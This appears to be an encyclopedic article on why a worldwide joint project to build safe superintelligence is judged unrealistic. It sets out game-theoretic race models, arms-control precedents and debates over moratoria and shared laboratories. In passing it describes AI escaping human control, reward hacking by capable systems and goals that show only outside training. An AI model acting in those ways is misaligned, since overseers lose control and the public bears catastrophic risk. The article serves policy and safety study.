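# Why a worldwide joint project to build safe superintelligence is considered unrealistic

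## What a joint project would be, and the case against expecting one

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Many researchers and company leaders who expect it think it could bring enormous benefits, or could escape human control and end human life. Because either outcome would affect everyone, some of them have hoped that the world's powers would build it together, in a single careful project that serves everyone. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, imagined an international counterpart of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where the best scientists would take the last steps together, and philosophers and economists would help work out what people want from the technology. In the same answer, reproduced in *Hassabis on the future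 of AI* (2026), he conceded that a pause by one company, a nation or even the whole West would be no use without the rest of the world, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

Many others think the project will never happen. They expect states to race, cheat, stay out or quarrel over control, and conclude that anyone planning for superintelligence should plan for a world without such a project. The argument dates from the 2000s and draws on game theory, the history of arms control and AI research.

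### Superintelligence and friendly AI

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable. They think it may follow soon after AGI, because AI systems could speed up the design of their successors. People who propose international projects often use "AGI" for either level.

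Since September 2026 the US government has used "superintelligence" in a much weaker sense. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the phrase is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and that the Chinese State Council called the same talks an AI dialogue. An agreement on "super intelligence" in this sense could therefore cover only ordinary AI.

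Friendly AI is AI whose goals and behaviour are good for people. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for AI with a benevolent design. Most researchers now say "aligned". Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why alignment is hard. First, trainers reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Second, many different goals could have produced behaviour that looks right, so trainers may learn which goal a system has only when it meets a situation unlike its training.

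### One project and no others

A joint project, in the strict sense, is a single international effort to build superintelligence, with competing efforts stopped or absorbed. The clearest blueprint is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes one highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Member states would outlaw large training runs everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. The paper does not address whether governments would be willing to sign such an agreement.

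Four other arrangements resemble this one and often go under the same heading of "cooperation on AI".

Under a moratorium, nobody builds superintelligence for a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one led by the United States and China. Their coalition would cap the scale of AI training, track specialised chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. The agreement would halt development rather than move it into a shared laboratory.

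In a national project, one state tries to build superintelligence before its rivals do. Rendall and colleagues cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended that the American government fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. Allies might join such a programme, but as long as the main rival stays outside, it is still one side's attempt to beat the other.

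An inspection agency would supervise companies and states as they went on developing AI separately, but would not build AI itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety rules, inspects facilities and gives members benefits in return for their openness.

In shared safety research, rivals pool what they know about making AI safe or checking on one another, but keep their own programmes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a precedent from 1988, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested seismic methods for monitoring a treaty on nuclear tests while still competing in weapons. The paper attributes such cooperation to the nature of the technology, since every country gains when all adopt the same means of checking. Rendall and colleagues think that collaboration on AI safety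 might succeed even if every larger scheme fails.

The arrangements differ most in what a great power gives up. It gives up little by sharing research, but in a joint project it closes its own programme and lets the most powerful technology ever made be built in a laboratory it does not control.

A joint project would need a ban on rival projects, mainly because careful development is slower than careless development, a disadvantage that researchers call the safety tax. If competitors remained, a cautious international laboratory would be racing them, and would probably be slow. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which proposed the same consortium, relied on a global cap on computing power to free the consortium's scientists from competitive pressure. A ban also matters because building a safe system does not stop others from building an unsafe one, unless somebody uses the safe system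 to police them. And a joint laboratory may itself help outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that techniques discovered inside their consortium, if leaked, could make the largest models outside it considerably more capable.

The members of a joint project must therefore find and stop every other serious effort, just as they would under a moratorium. They also face problems that a moratorium avoids. Their laboratory must succeed in building safe superintelligence, and they must agree on who directs it, whose values the AI will serve, how to divide the gains, and what happens when scientists go home with what they have learned.

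However, states that sign a moratorium receive only safety in return, while members of a joint project can also hope for a share in the result. Hausenloy and colleagues count on that hope to draw in countries that would otherwise have no say. A government might accept a ban that leads to a shared laboratory but refuse an indefinite one. A joint project is therefore not necessarily less likely than a moratorium, though it is no easier to enforce.

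### Two games

Rivals with opposed aims can both gain from a joint outcome. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two equally strong groups racing to build the first AGI. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to end the animal suffering in them. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has a 50% chance of winning, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. Both would therefore be better off with any guaranteed compromise that each values at more than 50.

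Even if such a bargain exists, the parties may not reach it. A coordination problem, in the broad sense, is any situation in which parties acting separately get a result worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Two simple games represent the forms that matter most here.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The table applies this structure to two states that have agreed not to race for superintelligence. The numbers are illustrative, and the first in each cell is State A's payoff.

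| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **State A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B can reason the same way, so both race and each gets 1, when each would have got 10 if both had held back. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this reasoning to arms races, arguing that mutual restraint would benefit every state but that states cannot achieve it because no authority above them can enforce an agreement.

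Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject this picture for superintelligence. They describe a trust game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect if it expects the other to defect. These are their numbers:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
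| **State A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two tables differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which was 12 before and is 2 here. Katzke and Futerman set it so low because they expect a lone racer to face a war with rivals who see what is coming, an AI that nobody can control, or a small group at home that uses the AI to seize power. If those dangers are serious, a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race.

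Here, whether A should hold back depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one in nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 11*p*, which is more than 10*p* for any *p*, so reassurance doesn't change A's choice and only enforcement helps.

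Which table fits depends largely on how much better off the first builder of superintelligence is than its rival (the winner's advantage) and on how likely the builder is to lose control. Neither quantity is known, and formal models of the race produce different results depending on the values assumed. Both tables also leave out much of what a joint project involves. They include only two of the world's many players, who choose between racing and restraint and cannot bargain over who runs the laboratory.

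### How the argument developed

In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies against catastrophe by how many people must cooperate. Some require everyone, so a single defector or a small group can wreck them. Yudkowsky thought these unworkable. Others require a majority, such as most of a legislature or most of the world's countries. These sometimes succeed, but they take enormous effort and often decades. Local strategies require only enough talent, money and determination in one place to accomplish one task. Yudkowsky observed that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

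A majority strategy is adequate for AI only if one defector cannot cause a global catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought that whether one can is a fact of nature that no policy can change. Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence and concluded that the first AI to cross the threshold would probably decide the outcome, so somebody had to build a friendly one before anyone built a worse one, which is a local strategy. A joint project is only partly local. Running its laboratory is a local task, but the ban on development outside the project comes close to needing unanimity, which Yudkowsky thought hopeless.

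Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was more hopeful. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide, summarises the section on collaboration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If several projects are close to success and the first will get most of the benefit, each has a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Collaboration would remove that reason, slow the work down, spread ideas about safety and lead to a fairer distribution of the gains. Bostrom thought fairness might be easier to agree on than people expect, since a second fortune adds less to a person's life than the first. However, an international project might warrant security so strict that it would be nearly infeasible, with the laboratory almost cut off from the world.

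Bostrom argued that powers should start the project early, while none of them knows who would gain most from going it alone, but at that stage nobody thinks it important enough to bother. In the meantime, he proposed a shared norm, the common good principle, under which superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, objected that a secretive international effort makes little sense if developing AI takes long, incremental work, and that an AI arms race among firms and states was already under way. Powers have since become less uncertain about who would gain most. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's insistence that the United States is leading China and all others, and a government that believes it is ahead has less reason to pool its work.

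Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, use the word "local" differently from Yudkowsky. For them a local solution makes one particular AI safe, and a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They sort the global solutions into four groups:

- no AI, because governments ban it or something else prevents it;
- one AI, which stops anyone from creating others;
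- many AIs that police one another, in what other writers call a multipolar outcome, a world of several powerful AIs or AI-holding powers with none dominant;
- humans inside AI, with people augmented until they form part of the system.

The joint project belongs to the second group, under the name "AI CERN". It would build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat above human level that would watch the world and prevent anyone from making a dangerous AI. Turchin and colleagues thought that this might require a united world government, which was unlikely to appear peacefully, and that the opportunity might already have passed because many large companies had their own projects. They estimated that there were around a hundred AI teams and that about ten companies did most of the research. But they also wrote that most countries might give up some sovereignty to the United Nations if a computer virus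 with some AI in it devastated infrastructure, or if the first self-improving AI failed spectacularly.

### The argument in six premises

The objections in these works and in later ones combine into an argument with six premises, here in their strongest form.

1. Racing pays each state. The first to build superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, so each does better to press ahead whatever the rest do.
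2. Promises to share cannot be trusted. Whoever ends up in control of a superintelligence will have the power to break the bargain and may well have the motive, which makes this a commitment problem.
3. Cheating cannot be detected. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, would have to find secret work that consists of software, chips and a few skilled people.
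4. Too many parties must agree. Any capable state or company that stays outside, a holdout, could build superintelligence while the members wait.
5. The parties cannot agree on control and values. Governments with opposed political systems would have to settle who commands the project and what its AI is for.
6. The political will is missing in the time available. Leaders would have to accept a large loss of sovereignty before superintelligence exists to frighten them.

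All six premises are open to dispute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges the first, arguing that plain self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. The optimism of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counts against the last premise; he said in September 2026 that a Chinese-American deal on AI should fit on a single page. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) replied that the two governments had not held official talks on AI since 2024. Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks, and their governments established the new dialogue at the September summit, though a dialogue is a much smaller commitment than a shared laboratory.

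The argument is strong because each of its six premises describes an obstacle that could stop the project by itself, so a defender of the project has to answer all six. But getting past one obstacle can make others easier to get past. A disaster that frightened governments into action would also make them more willing to admit inspectors and compromise over control, and good inspection would make promises easier to believe. Treating the obstacles as independent therefore understates the project's chances. If it had an even chance of getting past each one, multiplying those chances would give it a 1 in 64 chance of getting past all six, and the true figure would be higher.

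### Impossible, unlikely, or not to be relied on

People who call a joint project unrealistic may mean any of three things, and the evidence each would need is very different.

Calling a joint project impossible means that no plausible course of events leads to one. Yudkowsky's remark about unanimous strategies comes close to this claim, which is hard to defend because a single plausible path would refute it. The disaster that Turchin, Denkenberger and Green describe could be such a path.

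Most informed sceptics seem to mean that a joint project is unlikely. This is a forecast based on the interests and habits of particular governments, and it can change when those do.

The claim that nobody should rely on the project is a judgement about planning, and it needs much weaker support. Someone who gave the project a 30% chance of success could work full-time to raise that chance and still think it reckless to have no other plan. The judgement holds unless success is nearly certain or preparing for failure isn't worthwhile.

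Conflating the three does some harm if the trust game is the right model. In that game, a state's best choice depends on what it expects others to do, so a general belief that nobody will cooperate is enough to make cooperation fail. Rendall and colleagues raise this worry about China, which may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same belief wouldn't do this harm, because both sides would race anyway.

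### Whether agreement would be enough

MIRI opposes a joint project because it believes nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely, whether or not states agree to cooperate. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes this case by comparing the project to a team of alchemists from every nation, who could no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist could, even if they all agreed on a plan. Yudkowsky had already used the comparison in a draft of the 2008 chapter, which likened the hopes of some early AI researchers to alchemy because they expected a good result without knowing the mechanism that would produce it.

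The supplement also argues that the head of an international laboratory would have to refuse thousands of research proposals, possibly for decades, from scientists who promise cures for cancer and untold wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an ordinary official could do this. They point to the Chernobyl reactor and the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers went ahead after repeated delays because another delay would have been embarrassing.

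The technical half of the objection is stronger than the institutional half. If nobody can align a superintelligence, shared ownership of the laboratory does not help. The institutional half relies on two cases chosen because they ended in disaster, and it does not count the projects whose managers kept saying no. MIRI itself says it is less confident about this half. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis foresaw the danger. Their consortium would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones, expand only after proving them safe, and otherwise stop and wait. MIRI doubts that people would obey that rule for decades.

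Whether states could set up a joint project and whether they should are separate questions, and people answer them in every combination. Hassabis wants the project but sees how difficult it would be. MIRI campaigns for a worldwide ban, so it cannot regard global agreement as hopeless, but it does not want the joint laboratory that others would pair with a ban. Evidence on one question seldom settles the other. A perfect method of inspection, for example, would make an agreement easier to enforce but would not align the AI that the project built.

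The two questions are connected through the payoffs. If governments came to believe MIRI, the expected reward for racing alone would fall sharply, the situation would resemble the trust game, and a ban would be easier to reach. If scientists learned to align superintelligence reliably, a joint project would be much safer to run, but the reward for building alone would also grow, so members would be more tempted to leave.

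## Whether racing serves each state's interest

The first premise is that each state does better by racing for superintelligence, whatever the others do. Whether this is true depends on how much a state gains by coming first, how much faster it can go by taking risks, and how much worse a disaster would be than losing the race. In formal models that combine these quantities, some values make racing the better choice whatever the rival does, while others lead two entirely selfish states to both prefer holding back.

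### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. The losers' precautions make no difference, since only the first AI counts.

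A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and those wins become riskier. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and μ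 = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

More teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its victory riskier. Enmity between teams also raises the danger because they mind losing more. A larger μ lowers it because differences in skill then outweigh most of what a team could gain by skimping on safety.

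Knowledge of rivals can also raise the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. But public knowledge is safer than private if skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because they make a weak winner less likely. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and the importance of skill μ =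 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that rival groups should merge. But their model doesn't show whether states would want to, because every team in it is already racing and chooses only how careful to be. The model also sets the value of a disaster at 0, so a team that also values defeat at 0 must regard the two as equally bad. A government could dread defeat and still think everyone's death far worse, which would give it more reason for caution than such a team has.

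### Luck and secrecy

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the best score always wins. The two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also trade safety for speed, but a lead only makes victory more likely. How much more likely depends on *m*, the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is near 0, the outcome is close to a coin toss, and as *m* grows, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

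Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above that. If luck matters, even close rivals gain little by sacrificing safety and soon stop doing so, whereas a state that merely suspects it is behind keeps taking risks.

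Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to catch up, but he offered no proof, and they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of the race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its bomb programme and set off no race. There is only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The danger in the missile race also came from the size of the arsenals, whereas the model concerns accidents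 during development.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how a race can change as its goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It raised spending sharply, and later went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, the race will grow more dangerous as states become better able to judge how close they are to superintelligence, and the openness that helped early on will become harmful.

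Two further results count against restraint. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. And if one government minds disasters less than the other, its recklessness makes the more careful government reckless too.

### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues test the first premise more directly. Each of two states chooses either to race or to pause, and losing control of a superintelligence can be far worse than losing to the rival. Five quantities determine the result:

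- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth. At parity it is 0.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is what a state loses if its rival wins safely. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything and at *W* = 0 the loser does equally well.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states. An uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −*C* to each.
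- Uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck decides the winner. Mathematically it is the inverse of the decisiveness *m*.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racer that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If a state's own safety level is *s* and its rival's is *r*, its expected utility is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

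The first bracket covers the case where the state wins, and *s* is the probability that its victory is safe. The second covers the case where it loses and, depending on the rival's precautions, either gets 1 − *W* or shares in a catastrophe. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses speeds up as much as it would with an extra 0.15 of capability.

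Take two states at parity, with a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and little luck (σ = 0.1). If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. State A's expected utilities are then:

| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123*C* |
| **State A races** | 0.695 − 0.123*C* | 0.425 − 0.150*C* |

If B pauses, A prefers to pause once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call this the cooperation threshold, and a mutual pause is stable above it. If B races, A prefers to pause only once *C* exceeds about 8.9, the unilateral break threshold. At that point, the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is nearly nine times the gap between victory and defeat.

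The second threshold is much higher because pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe far less when B is racing. If B has paused, A can cut the risk from 12.3% to zero by pausing too. If B is racing, A can cut it only from 15% to 12.3% by pausing, since B will probably win anyway, and A's own chance of victory falls from 50% to 18%.

For other values, a state whose chance of winning is *P* when both make the same choice has these thresholds, with *B* standing for (1 − *s*)/σ:

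- cooperation: *C* = *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1;
- unilateral break: *C* = *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to distinguish four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. Trust is the trust game, in which a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it has no other hope of catching up. In the example above, at parity, a *C* below 1.6 gives Preemption, a *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 gives Trust, and a higher *C* gives Safe Harmony.

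Subversion requires a gap between the racers. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2, slightly more than a racer gains by cutting corners, it pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The laggard pauses only when *C* exceeds about 3.6, so between those values it keeps racing while the leader pauses. Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. At parity, that would require a *C* of 8.9. A clear lead therefore makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause, but it also removes much of the need for trust.

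### What a promise to share would change

The thresholds are sensitive to luck and to the prize. For two states at parity they are:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pause stable above | Pausing best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1 | σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7 | σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 0 | any | −1 | −1 |

When luck matters more, cutting corners buys less, and both thresholds fall. When the loser keeps 30% of the prize, they fall again. At *W* = 0 both stand at −1, which means that racing would pay only if a catastrophe were better than a safe victory. In other words, racing never pays. In this model, a promise to share the benefits would remove the motive to race, provided that both states believed it. (Whether a state could believe such a promise is another matter, because the winner would have the power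 to break it.)

The sharing need not even be equal. If two states of equal strength have a joint project and one leaves to race the other for a winner-takes-all prize, leaving is worth 0.695 − 0.123*C* by the figures above. A member that thought catastrophe no worse than defeat (*C* = 0) would stay for a share worth about 70% of sole victory, and one with a *C* of 1.6 would stay for half. How much a share is worth depends on what governments want. They can share cures and economic growth, and even security if neither side can then dominate the other. But they cannot share supremacy, so a government that wants it for its own sake will value any share much less.

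The older models support the same conclusion, since teams without enmity choose complete safety in both. This agreement follows partly from the models' assumptions, because states that don't mind who wins have nothing to race for, though they might still be in a hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into three parts: impatience, the harm that each developer imposes on others and leaves out of its own calculation, and the contest for the prize. Sharing the prize addresses the contest, but an ageing leader who hopes that superintelligence will extend life would still have reason to hurry. Roussel and colleagues leave out impatience by counting a safe victory after a pause as equal to one today.

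*W* may also be well below 1 without any promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that building AGI first would confer a decisive strategic advantage. Dominating a rival may take a lead of many steps, and leads are hard to keep when spies can steal a finished model and followers can train their systems on the leader's outputs. The main counterargument is that AI systems might find better ways to train their successors, so that a small lead grows quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard whether this would happen as an open question, and *W* is at least as uncertain.

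### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues call the cautious option a moratorium, but in their formula a mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence, in complete safety and without losing anything by the delay. In an ordinary moratorium, nobody builds it. Suppose a state values that situation at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat when *W* = 1. A state that broke the moratorium would have no competitor and would be certain to win, so *C* would have to exceed about 2.3, instead of 1.6, for the pause to be stable. If the rival is already racing, pausing would only let it win and leave the risk of catastrophe at 15%, so no value of *C* would make pausing the better reply. Safe Harmony is therefore no longer possible, and Trust is the best that two states can hope for.

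The original assumption fits a joint project better than a moratorium, because a joint project would aim to build superintelligence carefully. But a safety level of 1 means that careful builders never fail, and MIRI's objection to a joint laboratory is that nobody can currently reach that level. Any risk in the laboratory would make cooperating less valuable and raise the cooperation threshold.

The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These estimates cover AI as a whole and don't measure how much risk racing would add. In the model, the safety that a racer gives up also determines both its risk of catastrophe and its gain in speed. A state that accepts a risk of only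 1% therefore gains almost no speed, and the thresholds at parity (with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1) become 3.8 and 4.2. If breaking a moratorium instead meant certain victory at a 1% risk, *C* would have to exceed 49 to deter it. Governments that think they can race at little risk are therefore much harder to restrain than the model implies.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Their model treats each state as a single rational actor, whereas real policy comes from agencies, companies and election campaigns with their own aims. The model includes only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would shrink the range in which a pause is stable. Both states in the model also agree on *C*, but in practice each government acts on its own estimate, which polls and accidents may change. A government that fears a catastrophe must still judge whether its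 rival fears one too.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Many advocates of racing assume that states face a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race because the temptation to break out and reach superintelligence first would be too great. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it, which makes deterrence possible, whereas building an uncontrollable AI is the same act as "firing" it. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

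The essay responds with a calculation. Let the value be 0 if nobody builds, *w* for a state that wins safely, −*w* for one that loses, and −*d* for both if the winner loses control, which happens with probability *q*. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*w* − *qd*. This is negative when *q* is greater than *w*/(*w* + *d*), and a state should then hold back if its rival does. Ash's 50% threshold is correct if losing control is only as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a trust game, in which each state does better by holding back only if the other does too.

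The crossover doesn't depend on the value of losing, which answers the objection that defeat would be too terrible to risk. But that value does affect how much trust a state needs. With *d* at nine times *w* and *q* at 15%, holding back is the better choice only if a state is at least 63% confident that its rival will hold back too. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, one chance in nine (about 11%) is enough. Both tables describe trust games, but two suspicious governments that could cooperate under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs might fail to under the essay's.

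The ratio of doom to victory depends on values as well as facts. One commenter on the essay pointed out that someone who hopes to fill the universe with good lives might prize victory as highly as they dread extinction, and that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A calculation of national interest leaves out both considerations, but the people who make the decision may have them in mind.

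Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, take neither side. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second *B*. If either accelerates, both also pay a cost *c* for the extra risk. A baseline country facing an accelerated one has a chance *x*, less than half, of finishing first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

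(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is also stable, if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other doesn't. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%, that gain is 2.4, so a shared cost of 2 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 releases them.

At parity, this is the same condition as Roussel and colleagues' cooperation threshold, with *A* − *B* corresponding to the winner's advantage and *c* to the expected loss from a lone racer's accident. The two models differ in how they treat a rival that is already racing. Abraham and colleagues apply the full loss whenever anyone accelerates, so a country cannot lower the risk by holding back alone and always does better by joining in. A mutual race therefore remains stable in their model, however large the danger. They conclude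 that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have some way to check on each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The dispute is therefore about the size of the payoffs, and some arguments against racing lower a payoff without changing which choice is better for each side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual restraint gives each side 3, a mutual race gives each 2, and a lone racer gets 4 while its rival gets 0. After describing the catastrophes that a race could cause, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Each side still does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than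 0). If the other payoffs stay the same, the dilemma ends only when the lone racer's payoff falls below 3. Their doubts about the winner's advantage could lower it that far, as could a belief that even a lone racer would probably lose control of its AI.

### Races that unfold over time

States can watch each other, slow down and speed up again, which may allow cooperation that a single choice would not. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in rounds, each of which may or may not produce AGI, while both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose that accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 1 if AGI arrived in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, a country that has committed itself to one course will hold back if restraint earns it at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1. Restraint may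 well earn less than accelerating, since faster development gives companies better products to sell.

The threat of a permanent race can deter countries from accelerating. Under a "grim trigger", both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat sustains restraint whenever countries gain more per round from mutual restraint than from a mutual race. But it works only if the other side can detect a breach and has time to punish it, and that time shrinks as AGI approaches. Cooperation is therefore easiest to sustain when superintelligence seems distant, but governments then have the least reason to negotiate about it.

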